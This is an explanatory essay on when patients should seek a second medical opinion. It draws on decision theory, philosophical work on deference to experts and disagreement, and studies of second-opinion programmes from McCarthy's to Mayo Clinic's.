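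So far the patient has had to choose between operating and never operating, but often she can also wait and learn more before deciding. Economists studied this option in the 1970s because of decisions such as whether to build on wild land, which nobody can restore afterwards. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, showed that preserving such land has extra value when people may learn more about what it is worth, because they can still build on it later.

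Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying a decision to commit to an irreversible action, and lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. It also arises in business. For example, a company that buys fishing boats can't easily turn them into anything else if the fish disappear. Fisher (1997) recounts in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later found a positive option value in investment decisions that are both uncertain and irreversible.

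Suppose the patient can wait a month for another scan, which will show for certain whether she needs the operation, and that the delay means a loss of 10 units if she does. The scan would spare her the expected loss of 15 from operating now, while the delay has an expected loss of 8.5, so waiting leaves her 6.5 units better off. She would miss this gain if she compared only operating now with refusing the operation permanently.

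In this case, waiting for the scan is better than even a free second opinion, which would leave her with an expected loss of 9.9. Another surgeon is only one possible source of information, and Pettigrew's framework lets people compare sources by what each would change and what it would cost. In his example, a detective searching through a day of security footage learns that a DNA test is cheap after all and switches to the test.

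Operating now is better than waiting for the scan if the month's delay would harm a patient who needs surgery by more than about 17.6 units. Starting treatment now is also better if the patient can reverse it with little harm. Starting the tablets from the earlier example at once has an expected loss of only 3, so she should start now and stop later if the scan shows that she doesn't need them.

### Declining free advice to avoid risk

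Lara Buchak rejects a different part of Good's argument. In standard decision theory, a cautious person is someone for whom additional gains are worth less and less, and Good's theorem still applies to her. Buchak thinks people may also reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcomes. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she argues that it can then be rational to decide without looking for more evidence, because the risk that the evidence will mislead outweighs its possible benefit.

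In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) explain how her theory works. An option's value is the value of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement, weighted according to the chance of getting at least that much. If the weight equals the chance, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person may use a smaller weight, such as the square of the chance, so that a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%.

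Suppose a patient with a bone tumour values life after amputation at 70 units, and that outcome is certain. An operation to save the limb has an even chance of success, and she values success at 100 and failure at 0. She weights each outcome by the square of its probability, so she values the operation at 25 and prefers amputation. A second surgeon, who is right 85% of the time, offers a free opinion. If he is encouraging, the chance of success rises to 85%, so she values the operation at 72 and chooses it over amputation.

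Before the appointment, however, she can foresee that asking would give her a 42.5% chance of 100 units, a 50% chance of 70 and a 7.5% chance of 0. With her weights, this prospect is worth about 65 units, less than the 70 she can have by not asking, so she declines the free opinion. Someone with the same values who maximised expected utility would accept it, because it would raise her average from 70 to 77.5.

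Campbell-Moore and Salow cite a 1988 proof by Peter Wakker that the problem arises in every theory, not only Buchak's, that permits exceptions to Savage's reasoning about the businessman. It does depend on the patient being unable to bind herself. If she could decide on amputation in advance and keep to it whatever the surgeon said, hearing him would do her no harm. Buchak suggested that avoiding evidence might be a fault in a person as an inquirer, even when it serves her goals. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can sometimes be right even for someone who only wants accurate beliefs. They leave open whether that is a reason to accept such avoidance or to reject the caution.

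The exception affects second opinions less than one might expect, because caution can also make advice more valuable. If the patient in the original surgery example squares her chances, the second opinion is worth about 9.3 units to her instead of 5.1. It cuts her risk of the worst outcome, a needless operation, from 15% to about 2%, and she cares about that more than most people do. Caution usually favours asking when the first adviser recommends the drastic step, but counts against it when the first adviser recommends the safe course and an encouraging second adviser might tempt her to gamble.

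### Patients who do not know the probabilities

One objection is that patients don't have these numbers. A patient can't look up the chance that she needs an operation, or how often a particular surgeon is right about cases like hers. Researchers have struggled even with much broader questions. Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) reviewed the literature on insurers' second-opinion programmes for surgery and concluded that their value remained an open question, because every study lacked a proper control group, didn't fully account for costs and outcomes, or was too small or too short.

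Rough ranges are often enough to decide whether to ask. Suppose the patient can say only that she has a 70% to 85% chance of needing the operation, and that another surgeon would be right 80% to 90% of the time. With the original costs, the second opinion is worth between 1.8 and 22.8 units. For the tablets, which she can stop at a cost of 20, the same ranges give a value between 0 and 1.2. If the appointment costs her 1.5 units, she should ask about the operation but not the tablets, wherever the true figures lie in those ranges. If it costs 10 units, she still shouldn't ask about the tablets, but the ranges are too wide to settle whether she should ask about the operation.

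She can also skip putting a figure on each mistake and simply ask herself how sure she would have to be before agreeing to the operation. Or she can imagine the second surgeon disagreeing and ask what she would do. If she would go ahead anyway, his opinion can't improve this decision, though it may comfort her. Sometimes even this is too much effort. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, notes that when many options are nearly alike, as with cans on a supermarket shelf, it makes sense to pick one without working out which is best.

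The simple questions can mislead patients, who may only imagine answers they already know about. Henry Nell, for example, might have expected another surgeon to say "amputate" or "don't amputate", and he would have had good reason to ignore a bare "don't". He changed his decision because of an operation that his local oncologist hadn't offered. The calculation can include the chance of hearing about something new, but that chance is hard to estimate, and leaving it out makes second opinions look less useful than they are.

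A more serious problem is that the patient's estimate comes mostly from the surgeon whose advice she is thinking of checking. Suppose he says he is 95% sure, but only 80% of the patients he is so sure about actually need the operation. At 95% a second opinion is worth nothing, so she doesn't get one, even though it would have been worth 9.8 units at 80%. This is the strongest argument for a fixed rule, since an overconfident adviser can persuade a patient that there is no need to check. Yet a rule that only made her see another surgeon wouldn't help much. If the second surgeon disagreed and she still trusted the 95% figure, she would conclude there was a 77% chance she needed the operation, and have it. She would benefit only if she also let the disagreement lower her confidence in the first surgeon.

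### Where the firm rule leads to different choices

On either view, a patient who might or might not need an operation should get a second opinion if she has time to spare and a competent surgeon nearby. The views differ when the first opinion is already close to certain or when waiting is harmful. If she really has a 95% chance of needing the operation, someone following the rule still sees another surgeon, while someone weighing the value of information has the operation. A rule without an exception for emergencies would have her ask even if each day of delay did more harm than the advice could prevent.

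The value of information can also justify asking where the rule doesn't apply. If the patient in the tablets example has only a 25% chance of needing them, starting them and going without are equally good, and a second opinion is worth 10.5 units, about twice as much as in the irreversible surgery example. Checks that take very little effort can be worthwhile for the same reason. Weatherson gives the example of a host who has good evidence that a friend isn't allergic to peanuts but should not take it for granted when planning a meal, because a mistake could kill the friend and a text message would settle the question. He thinks that how far people may rely on their beliefs depends partly on how easily they can find out more.

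They also differ on when to stop. A rule of two opinions ends the search after the second surgeon, whatever he says. In the original example, if he agrees with the first, the chance that the patient needs the operation rises to 97%, and an equally good third surgeon couldn't change her decision. If he disagrees, the chance is 50%, and a third independent opinion would be worth 18 units, much more than the second was worth before she heard it. So she should stop if the two surgeons agree and ask a third if they disagree, unless the delay would be too harmful.

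This depends on the third surgeon being able to add something that rereading the same page of notes would not. Pettigrew allows that even a nearly useless check, such as pulling on a locked door a second time, may be rational if the stakes are very high and it takes almost no time or effort.

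## The case for relying on one adviser, and what to do when two disagree

The rule of always checking and the calculation of what a check is worth both depend on the patient being able to use a second answer well. That is easy when the two surgeons agree, but when they disagree, she has to decide which one to believe without medical training, and she may choose the wrong one. People who prefer a single adviser think she should put her effort into choosing a good doctor and then do what that doctor recommends.

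### Deference to one adviser

Philosophers call it deference when a patient adopts an adviser's judgement in place of her own instead of weighing it as one reason among others. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed a well-known defence of deference, first for political authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to somebody else's. His answer, roughly, is that an authority is legitimate for people who would act better on their own reasons by following its directives than by working out what to do themselves. A directive then gives them a "pre-emptive" reason, which replaces their other reasons. Raz thinks expert advice works the same way. He says, in a passage quoted in McMyler's *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (2014), that people must let the advice pre-empt their own assessment of the evidence: "If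 I do not do that, I do not benefit ..."

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, applies this idea to belief. If a patient conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what her doctor believes than by trying to work it out herself, his belief should replace her other reasons on the question. She needn't forget those reasons, just as a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it may still know she is in a hurry but doesn't weigh the hurry against the law. A review of Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes a further condition, that the reason for deferring must not depend on what the authority happens to believe. A patient who accepts her surgeon's advice only when it is what she hoped to hear is not deferring to him.

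The main argument for deference is that it leads to more correct decisions. Suppose a doctor is right in 90 of 100 decisions, a patient who has read about her illness would be right in 60, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 42 cases, and the doctor will be right in 36 of those. If the patient overrules him in a third of the disagreements, with no special insight into which ones he got wrong, she corrects two of his mistakes and adds 12 of her own. She is then right in 80 cases, when following his advice would have made her right in 90. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls this the track record argument and attributes it to Raz and Zagzebski, but rejects it. Zagzebski supports it with experiments in which people and rats predict whether a red or a green light will flash. When green comes up 75% of the time, the rats always choose green and are right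 75% of the time. People tend to predict green only 75% of the time, which makes them right in about 63% of cases.

A patient's own judgement may also be biased in one direction, since hardly anyone wants an amputation. Paulina Sliwa, whom Lackey quotes, makes a similar point about moral advice. People who worry that they are biased can't be sure that further reflection will be less biased, and advice is useful partly because it ends the reflection, which a second opinion starts again. Suppose surgeons recommend an operation to 80% of the patients who need it. If 100 such patients see one surgeon each, 20 will hear that they can do without it. If they all see two surgeons and refuse the operation whenever either advises against it, 36 will miss an operation they needed. With three surgeons, 49 would miss it.

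### Objections to deference

Lackey thinks nobody should defer completely. Zagzebski herself considers a patient whose physician tells her to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski replies that the patient can stop treating the physician as an authority, because she trusts her belief that this is too many pills more than her judgement that he is a good guide to her health. Lackey answers that the patient can only recognise the advice as absurd by comparing it with other things she knows, which deference was supposed to rule out.

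She also argues that complete deference isn't the most accurate policy, because a patient would do better to follow her doctor except when she knows he is wrong. If her right knee hurts and the surgeon marks the left one, she should point out the mistake. And a patient who always gives her doctor's advice more weight than her own reasons will have exactly the same track record as one who lets it replace them.

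McMyler accepts that experts can have authority over what people believe, but doubts that pre-emptive reasons, which Raz designed for actions, make sense for beliefs. This is less of a problem for patients than for philosophers, because a patient can agree to an operation on her surgeon's word and still wonder whether she needs it.

A bigger limitation is that the track record argument only compares the patient with her surgeon. It gives her a good reason not to overrule him because of something she has read. But a second surgeon is also an expert, and the argument gives no reason to think that one surgeon is more accurate than two. She could defer to surgeons in general and still want to hear from another.

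Her difficulty begins when the second surgeon disagrees. Lackey points out that if each authority's word replaces all her other reasons, she has no way to weigh one against the other. She can't believe both, and it seems wrong to disbelieve both if one has much better support. Lackey takes this as an objection to Zagzebski's theory. Someone who favours a single adviser could instead conclude that people who can't resolve such conflicts should avoid creating them. But if the patient later loses confidence in her one adviser, she will, as Lackey notes, have gathered no other evidence to fall back on.

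### Trust as a reason not to check

Relying on one doctor may also be better for the patient's relationship with that doctor. A doctor who has treated someone for years knows things that aren't in the referral letters, such as which side effects she will put up with and whether she takes her tablets. If she trusts him, she is more likely to tell him about her drinking or the doses she missed. A patient who has every recommendation checked may start to treat her doctor as one of several competing advisers, and he may become more guarded with her. That would affect all her later care, whereas each check concerns only one decision.

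This is plausible, but evidence that trust affects checking is easier to find than evidence that checking damages trust. *Choice of oncologist and influencing factors* (Agarwal, Whisenant and colleagues, 2025) analysed survey answers from 110 people with pancreatic cancer in an online patient registry, 68 of whom had seen another oncologist after the first. Patients who trusted and felt comfortable with their first oncologist had about a twelfth of the odds of seeing another, after adjustment for age, gender and the state of the disease.

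The sample is small, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from a hundredth to about two-fifths. Only three of the 26 patients who lacked trust had stayed with one oncologist, so a few different answers would have changed the result considerably. More than half of the patients who trusted their first oncologist (42 of 79) still saw another. Recommendations from relatives and friends seem to have mattered more than distrust. Two-thirds of the patients who saw another oncologist did so because of such a recommendation, and only about 30% said they lacked trust or comfort.

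The survey can't show whether these visits harmed the relationship with the first oncologist. Patients answered the questions about trust afterwards, so those who found an oncologist they preferred may have remembered the first one less kindly. The participants were also volunteers, most of them white, and made up about 5% of the people who had completed any survey in the registry. Still, 28 patients saw another oncologist and did not change their care, and 12 of them said their first oncologist was the best. For them, the second visit may have strengthened the relationship.

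Agarwal and colleagues also found that patients whose tumours surgeons could clearly remove were less likely to see another oncologist than patients with borderline or locally advanced tumours. They suggest that the first group has less reason to ask because their treatment is more certain. Patients therefore sought second opinions roughly where the value of information was higher. Trust is harder to assess as a guide, because it helps only if people tend to trust competent doctors. Of the 39 patients who changed their care, 17 did so because they felt more comfortable with the new oncologist, but a patient can feel comfortable with a kind doctor whose knowledge is out of date.

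### How a layperson can choose between two experts

The strongest argument for relying on one adviser is that a patient who couldn't judge whether the first surgeon was right can't judge which of two surgeons is right either. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. He assumes that the novice has no opinions on the subject that she can rely on and no time to become an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence that might still give her a good reason to trust one expert more than the other.

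A man with diabetes has a foot ulcer that has reached the bone. The surgeon at his local hospital recommends amputating the leg below the knee. A vascular surgeon in the next city recommends restoring the blood supply and cleaning out the wound.

He can begin with each surgeon's arguments. Most of their claims will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that someone outside the field can't tell whether they are true. The man can't judge whether a narrowed artery in his calf will stay open, though he can judge some other claims, such as whether he would manage to attend a clinic three times a week to have the wound dressed. If the vascular surgeon answers each of the local surgeon's objections, while the local surgeon never answers hers, this is some evidence that she knows more. Patients rarely get to watch such a debate, but he could take each surgeon's letter to the other and ask for a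 reply. Goldman warns against reading much into how quickly and smoothly somebody answers, because practised speakers can sound better informed than they are.

The man could also ask more surgeons and see which side has more support. Goldman uses probability theory to show when this helps. Suppose surgeon X recommends amputation, and surgeon Y then agrees. The weight of Y's agreement depends on this ratio:

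P(Y agrees | X recommends it and X is right) / P(Y agrees | X recommends it and X is wrong)

If Y is a junior colleague who goes along with X 95% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. If Y judges independently and is right 80% of the time, the ratio is 4. Goldman compares the first case to a guru's followers, who share all his beliefs and so can't confirm any of them. Y's agreement can still count after he has heard X's reasons, if he looks for problems X hadn't considered and agrees only after finding answers to them. For the man with the ulcer, two more surgeons from the local hospital may therefore count for less than one from elsewhere.

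Other experts can also tell him how good the two surgeons are. Qualifications are one form of expert judgment, but both surgeons are probably fully qualified. Their specialties differ, and he may not know which is more relevant to his foot. His family doctor could help, especially if he asks which surgeon she would send her own father to.

Goldman's fourth kind of evidence is bias. He cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Financial interest may not help a patient choose between the two surgeons, since each could be recommending an operation that they perform themselves. Goldman is more worried about biases that affect a whole field, because they are harder for outsiders to see. If vascular surgeons as a group are too optimistic about blocked arteries,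 a second vascular surgeon will probably be too optimistic as well.

Past results may be the best evidence. Goldman argues that a novice can use them without already knowing the right answers, because a claim that a layperson can't judge at one time can be obvious later. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. Similarly, the man can see whether a wound has healed even if he couldn't have predicted it, so he can ask each surgeon how many patients with wounds like his still had the leg a year later. The answers may mislead him if one surgeon accepts only the milder cases, and he won't learn from them how many of the patients who lost a leg could have kept it.

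Goldman describes his conclusion as mixed and concedes that novices will often lack good evidence, particularly about past results. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and doubts that weighing conflicting experts in these ways will reliably lead novices to a better justified judgement. For the foot ulcer, each kind of evidence might help a little, but none is likely to settle the question.

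This still doesn't justify seeing only one surgeon, because the man had to choose that surgeon too. He would have used the same evidence, including qualifications, reputation and his family doctor's advice. If he can't use it to choose between two surgeons who disagree, he had no better grounds for choosing the first one.

### Disagreement between equals

Sometimes the evidence doesn't favour either adviser. Philosophers have long debated what people should do when they find that someone equally competent disagrees with them. David Christensen, whom Marshall interviewed in *Disagreement*, defends conciliationism, the view that in many such cases each should become less confident. He imagines two weather forecasters with the same training and data who disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow, and who have been equally accurate in past disagreements. Even if both reasoned sensibly, each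 has learned that a forecast like theirs is less reliable in these circumstances than they thought.

Conciliationists usually add a principle of independence, under which a person judging who is more likely to be mistaken may not rely on the reasoning in dispute. A surgeon can't dismiss her colleague by saying that he must have misread the scan because it shows that the leg must be amputated. She can point out that he hasn't seen the latest scan or that he was at the end of a night shift.

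Thomas Kelly is a prominent critic of moving towards the other view automatically. He thinks that what people should believe also depends on the original evidence and on how well they have assessed it. If the scan clearly shows dead tissue but only one surgeon has read it correctly, it seems odd that both should end up equally unsure. Christensen admits that many excellent philosophers reject conciliationism, so by its own standard he shouldn't be very confident in it, and he suspects that he is a little more confident than it allows. He thinks a principle can be true even if following it sometimes means doubting it. He also says that he would want his own doctor to respond modestly if equally experienced colleagues disagreed about his treatment.

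Kelly's view may allow a surgeon who has read the scan correctly to keep her opinion, but the patient hasn't read it. If the two surgeons seem equally good to him, he has no reason to prefer the one he heard first. It would make sense for him to ask them to look at the scan together, since one of them may notice a mistake. In Marshall's interview, Christensen agrees with John Stuart Mill that serious discussion with opponents exposes errors, but adds that some errors remain. If the surgeons still disagree after a proper discussion, the patient should conclude that the question is uncertain, however sure each of them sounds.

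### Experts as advisers

Lackey proposes that people treat every expert as an adviser, not an authority, and weigh the expert's word as evidence alongside whatever else they know. Jurors already do this when the prosecution and the defence call experts who contradict each other. On this view, a second surgeon who disagrees with the first has still given the patient more evidence.

Lackey also thinks that patients can look for qualities other than accuracy, such as how clearly an expert explains the options and how well the expert listens. In one of her examples, Nancy studies a patient's test results and tells her colleague Matilda, an oncologist, only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Nancy is reliable, so Matilda knows the diagnosis, but Lackey thinks it is wrong for Matilda simply to announce it to the patient, because she couldn't answer his questions about it.

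One objection is that some patients know too little to have anything to weigh. Lackey replies that they may still have evidence about how reliable the expert is, and may reasonably give the advice so much weight that they are almost certain to follow it. For someone with only one doctor, this is very close to deference. The difference matters when two doctors disagree, because Lackey's patient is allowed to compare them.

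Her other criteria are less helpful for choosing between two treatments. Patients can often tell who explains things better, as she says, but the better explainer may be the worse surgeon. Explanations help most with the part of the decision that the patient knows more about than any doctor. The man with the ulcer knows how much he fears months of treatment that might fail, and how much losing the leg would change his life. A surgeon who asks about this can give him better advice, even if she is no better than others at predicting whether the wound will heal.

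### Combining opinions of unequal accuracy

Suppose a patient does know how accurate her two advisers are. One is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, their errors are independent, and before asking she thought the two possible answers equally likely. In 100 such cases, both advisers are right in 63 and both are wrong in three. They disagree in the remaining 34, and the better adviser is right in 27 of those, or 79%. If both possible mistakes are equally bad, she should therefore follow the better adviser whenever they disagree, which means the weaker one never changes what she does.

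The table shows how often she would be right with different advisers and different ways of deciding, again assuming independent errors.

| Accuracy of each adviser | How she decides | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Follows the adviser | 80% |
| 80%, 80% | Tosses a coin if they disagree | 80% |
| 80%, 80%, 80% | Follows the majority | 90% |
| 90% | Follows the adviser | 90% |
| 90%, 70% | Follows the better one | 90% |
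| 90%, 70% | Tosses a coin if they disagree | 80% |
| 90%, 70%, 70% | Follows the majority | 87% |

Much of this supports relying on one good adviser. Adding a second adviser who is only as good as the first doesn't make the patient right more often, because she can't tell which is right when they disagree. Taking a vote can make her right less often, since two weaker advisers will sometimes outvote a better one. Three advisers who are each right 70% of the time would all have to oppose one who is right 90% of the time before their answer became the more likely one.

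A third opinion helps when the advisers are about equally good. If each is right 80% of the time, the first two agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. In the other 32% the third adviser decides, so a patient who asks a third only after a disagreement will be right as often as if she had asked all three at the start. Third opinions are not unusual. In the pancreatic cancer registry, of the 68 patients who saw another oncologist, 31 saw more than one.

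The same arithmetic applies when a layperson has to judge between experts. Suppose the patient can pick out the better of the 90% and 70% advisers three times in four. She will be right 85% of the time if she sees only the adviser she picks, and also if she hears both and follows her pick when they disagree. Hearing both makes her more accurate only if what they say helps her tell which one is better, for instance because one of them can't answer the other's objection.

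These figures all treat the two mistakes as equally bad. In the earlier surgery example, a needless operation counts as 100 units of harm and a missed one as 60, so a second opinion can be valuable without making the patient right more often. She should have the operation only if the chance that she needs it is above 62.5%. If the 90% surgeon recommends it and the 70% surgeon disagrees, the chance is 79%, so she should still go ahead. The second surgeon would have to be right more than about 84% of the time to change her decision.

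### How people respond to conflicting advice

Psychologists usually study advice-taking by asking people to estimate a quantity, showing them someone else's estimate and letting them revise their own. People tend to stay closer to their first answer than they should, even when the adviser is just as accurate. A common explanation is that they know their own reasons but not the adviser's.

People who are slow to change their minds lose the most accuracy when their adviser knows much more than they do. Suppose a person and their adviser make independent errors of the same typical size. Averaging the two estimates would reduce the person's typical error by about 29%, and moving only 30% of the way towards the adviser's estimate would still reduce it by 24%. If the adviser's errors are half as large, it is best to move 80% of the way, which reduces the error by 55%. Moving 30% of the way then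 reduces it by only 28%.

Unlike the people in these experiments, patients usually have no estimate of their own to defend. They may become attached to the first doctor's opinion instead, but many follow the second. In *Improving quality of care for cancer patients through oncological second opinions*, Schulmeyer, Fasching and colleagues (2025) tracked 539 patients in Bavaria who had asked for a second opinion through their health insurer's telephone service. A tumour board at Erlangen University Hospital reviewed each case and the first recommendation. Three months later, 401 had followed the board's advice, 52 had followed part of it and 86 had not followed it.

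Many of these patients had probably heard much the same advice twice, in which case following the second opinion also meant following the first. The figures therefore don't show that three-quarters of patients prefer the second opinion when the two conflict. A better test is the 36 patients whose first recommendation did not comply with medical guidelines, since the board's advice did comply and so must have differed. Of these, 24 (67%) followed the board's advice, four followed part of it and eight did not follow it. Among patients whose first recommendation was complete and complied with the guidelines, 72% followed the board's advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results suggest that most patients will change course when a second opinion differs. But the group of 36 is small, and people who ring up for another opinion may already doubt the first.

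### Choosing the option that can be reversed

A common rule is to choose the reversible option when two advisers disagree and waiting would do little harm. Under this rule, the man with the foot ulcer would have the vascular treatment, since the surgeons could still amputate later.

The surgery example tests this rule. When her two equally good surgeons disagreed, the patient's expected loss was 50 units if she had the operation and 30 if she refused it for good. If she can instead wait a month for the conclusive scan, and the delay again does 10 units of harm when surgery is needed, her expected loss is 5, so the rule gives the right answer.

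The rule is less reliable when one surgeon is better than the other. If a surgeon who is right 90% of the time recommends the operation and nobody disagrees, the patient should wait for the scan only if the delay would do less than about 11 units of harm. If a second surgeon disagrees, that limit rises to about 26 when the second surgeon is right 70% of the time, but only to about 14 when the second surgeon is right 55% of the time. Someone who treats every disagreement as a reason to wait therefore lets even the least competent adviser delay the decision.

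The rule also depends on her learning something while she waits. Without the scan or other new evidence, she will face the same choice in a month, and repeatedly postponing the operation amounts to refusing it. When the better surgeon recommends the operation and the weaker one disagrees, refusing has an expected loss of about 48 units, compared with 21 for going ahead. She should then have the operation, even though it is irreversible and one surgeon opposes it.

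Waiting may also be riskier than it looks, because a few days' delay could kill the man if infection is spreading from the ulcer. Before choosing, he could ask both surgeons what signs, and by what date, would convince them that the leg has to come off. If they give similar answers, he can start the vascular treatment with an agreed point at which to stop, even though the surgeons still disagree about whether it will work.

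## What second medical opinions change, and whether patients are better off

Researchers have mostly counted how often a second doctor disagrees with the first, because nobody can say how often a particular surgeon is right about when to operate. For operations, this measure is called the nonconfirmation rate, the share of cases in which the second doctor does not endorse the first doctor's recommendation. In the 1970s, American insurers and politicians hoped to use it to work out how much surgery they could stop paying for.

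### The rise and decline of compulsory second opinions

Eugene McCarthy, a New York doctor, started the first large second-opinion programme in 1972 for a health fund that unions and employers ran together. In 1974 he reported on 1,356 patients, some of whom had chosen to get a second opinion, while others belonged to programmes that required one. The usually quoted figure is that the second surgeons did not confirm about 24% of the operations, although *State Evaluation of Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, gives 18.7%. Neither percentage can safely be applied to surgical patients in general, because patients who choose to ask often have doubts already, and some of those doubts will be well founded. McCarthy also reported savings of $2.63 for every dollar spent.

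A surgeon may also decline to confirm a recommended operation even if he doesn't think it is wrong. He may want another test first, or three months of medication, or a smaller operation. A woman facing a hysterectomy would want to know that she could try hormone treatment first. But that advice wouldn't mean she doesn't need the operation, and she may still have it later in the year.

Congress was looking for ways to limit the cost of public health insurance and took an interest in McCarthy's report. A House subcommittee held hearings on unnecessary surgery in 1976 and 1977. Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, began a voluntary second-opinion programme in 1978. Massachusetts and Michigan had already made second opinions compulsory for some operations under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Abt Associates, a research firm that evaluated both approaches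 for the government, concluded that only compulsory programmes could save money, because few patients used the voluntary ones. In Massachusetts the number of operations fell by 20%, which saved an estimated $1 million a year.

The HHS Office of Inspector General attributes such savings to the "sentinel effect", in which surgeons recommend fewer operations when they know a colleague will review their recommendations. If so, the nonconfirmation rate doesn't capture the full effect of a compulsory programme. But review may also deter surgeons from recommending operations that patients need, and a count of operations doesn't show which of those avoided were needed.

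In 1983 the same office urged the government to make second opinions compulsory in both Medicare and Medicaid, and expected this to save $157 million a year. The agency that ran the two schemes refused. In 1986 it proposed a rule for Medicaid covering at least ten common operations, but never completed it. By 1990 fourteen states had compulsory programmes, but the financial results were getting worse. Wisconsin's first evaluation, in 1981, found savings. Its second, in 1985, found that the programme broke even. In a third, only one of the two operations examined so far saved more than its reviews cost. Private insurers told the auditors that the large early savings were no longer possible because second surgeons now usually confirmed the first surgeon's recommendation.

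Michigan ended its second-opinion programme in 1990. Half of the patients whose second surgeon did not confirm the operation had it anyway, as the rules allowed, and in a separate hospital review only about 3% of operations were judged unnecessary. State officials also thought that surgeons had changed their recommendations as they got used to review, so the programme may no longer have been needed. Most other states had chosen precertification, in which a reviewer approves or refuses the treatment beforehand and the patient need not see another surgeon. This suits insurers, but patients lose a consultation they might value.

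The auditors eventually advised the government to drop the proposed rule because too few states had evaluated their programmes and the results conflicted. The programmes declined mainly because they stopped saving money. Hardly anyone asked whether they had been good for patients, and the studies that Lindsey and Newhouse reviewed did not settle the question.

### Patients whose surgery the second surgeon did not confirm

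*Second Surgical Opinion Programs* (Worner, Chen and colleagues, 1997) examined 5,601 second opinions that members of a service workers' union and their dependents obtained in 1993 and 1994. The second surgeons did not confirm the need for surgery in 490 cases, or 9%. The rate was 41% in plastic and reconstructive surgery and 22% in gynaecology. Hysterectomies, prostate operations and bunion operations were among those they rejected most often. According to insurance claims, 62% of the 490 patients had no operation in the following two years.

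That is about 304 people, or 5% of everyone who had a second opinion. It is probably close to the maximum number of operations the consultations themselves could have prevented. The real number may be lower, since some patients never have a non-urgent operation even when they are told they should. The claims also don't show how these people fared. A man who went two years without a prostate operation may not have needed it, or he may have been getting up five times a night to urinate. Worner and colleagues put the ratio of benefit to cost at 1.34, well below McCarthy's early figure.

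The nonconfirmation rate can be much higher than the share of operations that are unnecessary, because second surgeons make mistakes too. Suppose 5% of recommended operations are unnecessary and the second surgeon is right 90% of the time. Of 1,000 patients, 50 don't need surgery, and the second surgeon advises 45 of them against it, but also wrongly advises 95 of the other 950 against it. The nonconfirmation rate is then 14%, nearly three times the share of unnecessary operations, and two-thirds of the objections are wrong. If the second surgeon is right 98% of the time, the rate falls to 6.8% and most of the objections are correct. If a study reports only the nonconfirmation rate, readers can't tell whether most of the objections were correct.

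### How often diagnoses and treatments change

Most later studies are of patients who wanted a second opinion or whose doctors sent them for one. The most quoted figures come from Mayo Clinic, whose researchers compared the diagnosis at referral with the final diagnosis for 286 patients in 2009 and 2010. The diagnosis stayed the same for 12% of them, became more precise or changed in part for 66%, and changed completely for 21%. The clinic combined the last two groups and announced that as many as 88% of patients who come for a second opinion get a new or refined diagnosis.

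Most of that 88% were refinements, as one would expect when primary-care staff send their puzzling cases to a large specialist centre. Many of these patients were referred because nobody had worked out what was wrong, so they had no settled first opinion to check. The 21% describes patients already identified as difficult. The sample was also unusual in combining every patient referred by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant with an equal number chosen at random from those referred by doctors, although the results for the two groups did not differ significantly. The researchers counted Mayo's own final diagnosis as the right one.

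A much larger study covered 6,791 second opinions from Best Doctors, a service some American employers offered free to their staff. Specialists reviewed each patient's records. They confirmed the diagnosis in 57% of cases, clarified it in 17% and changed it in 14.8%, and they changed the recommended treatment in 37.4%. Treatment changes more often than diagnosis in most of these studies, probably because two doctors can agree on the diagnosis but weigh the risks of treatment differently.

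These are changes in advice, though, and patients don't always take it. MPR News' *Second opinions are often sought, but their value isn't clear* reports that 94.7% of those who answered a survey were satisfied, but only 61.2% expected to follow the recommendation. The employees had chosen to use the service, more than a fifth of them because their symptoms had not improved.

Second opinions offered less to patients at the general medicine clinic of the university hospital in Utrecht. In *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen (2020) reviewed the records of all 173 people who came there for a second opinion over about two years. Only 26 had arrived with a diagnosis, and the clinic replaced it for two of them. Of the other 147, mostly people with unexplained fatigue or pain, 21 received a diagnosis, so 23 people, or 13% of all patients, got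 a new diagnosis. Four of these diagnoses were a trapped nerve in the abdominal wall, a condition that many doctors overlook but this clinic knew to look for.

More than half of the Utrecht patients got a new treatment, though for over a quarter of those patients it included vitamins or iron. Symptoms improved or disappeared in 28% of all patients. The second opinion probably did not cause all of this improvement, because 22% of the patients who received neither a new diagnosis nor a new treatment also improved, and the records lack an outcome for a third of the whole group. Burger and colleagues accept that reassurance, a placebo effect or time may account for part of the improvement.

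Dutch patients have normally seen a specialist before they ask for a second opinion, and the second specialist has similar expertise and equipment. Mayo's patients went from primary care to one of the best-equipped hospitals in the world. Some of the difference between 13% and 21% may therefore come from seeing a specialist instead of a primary care doctor, which patients can want without doubting their first doctor.

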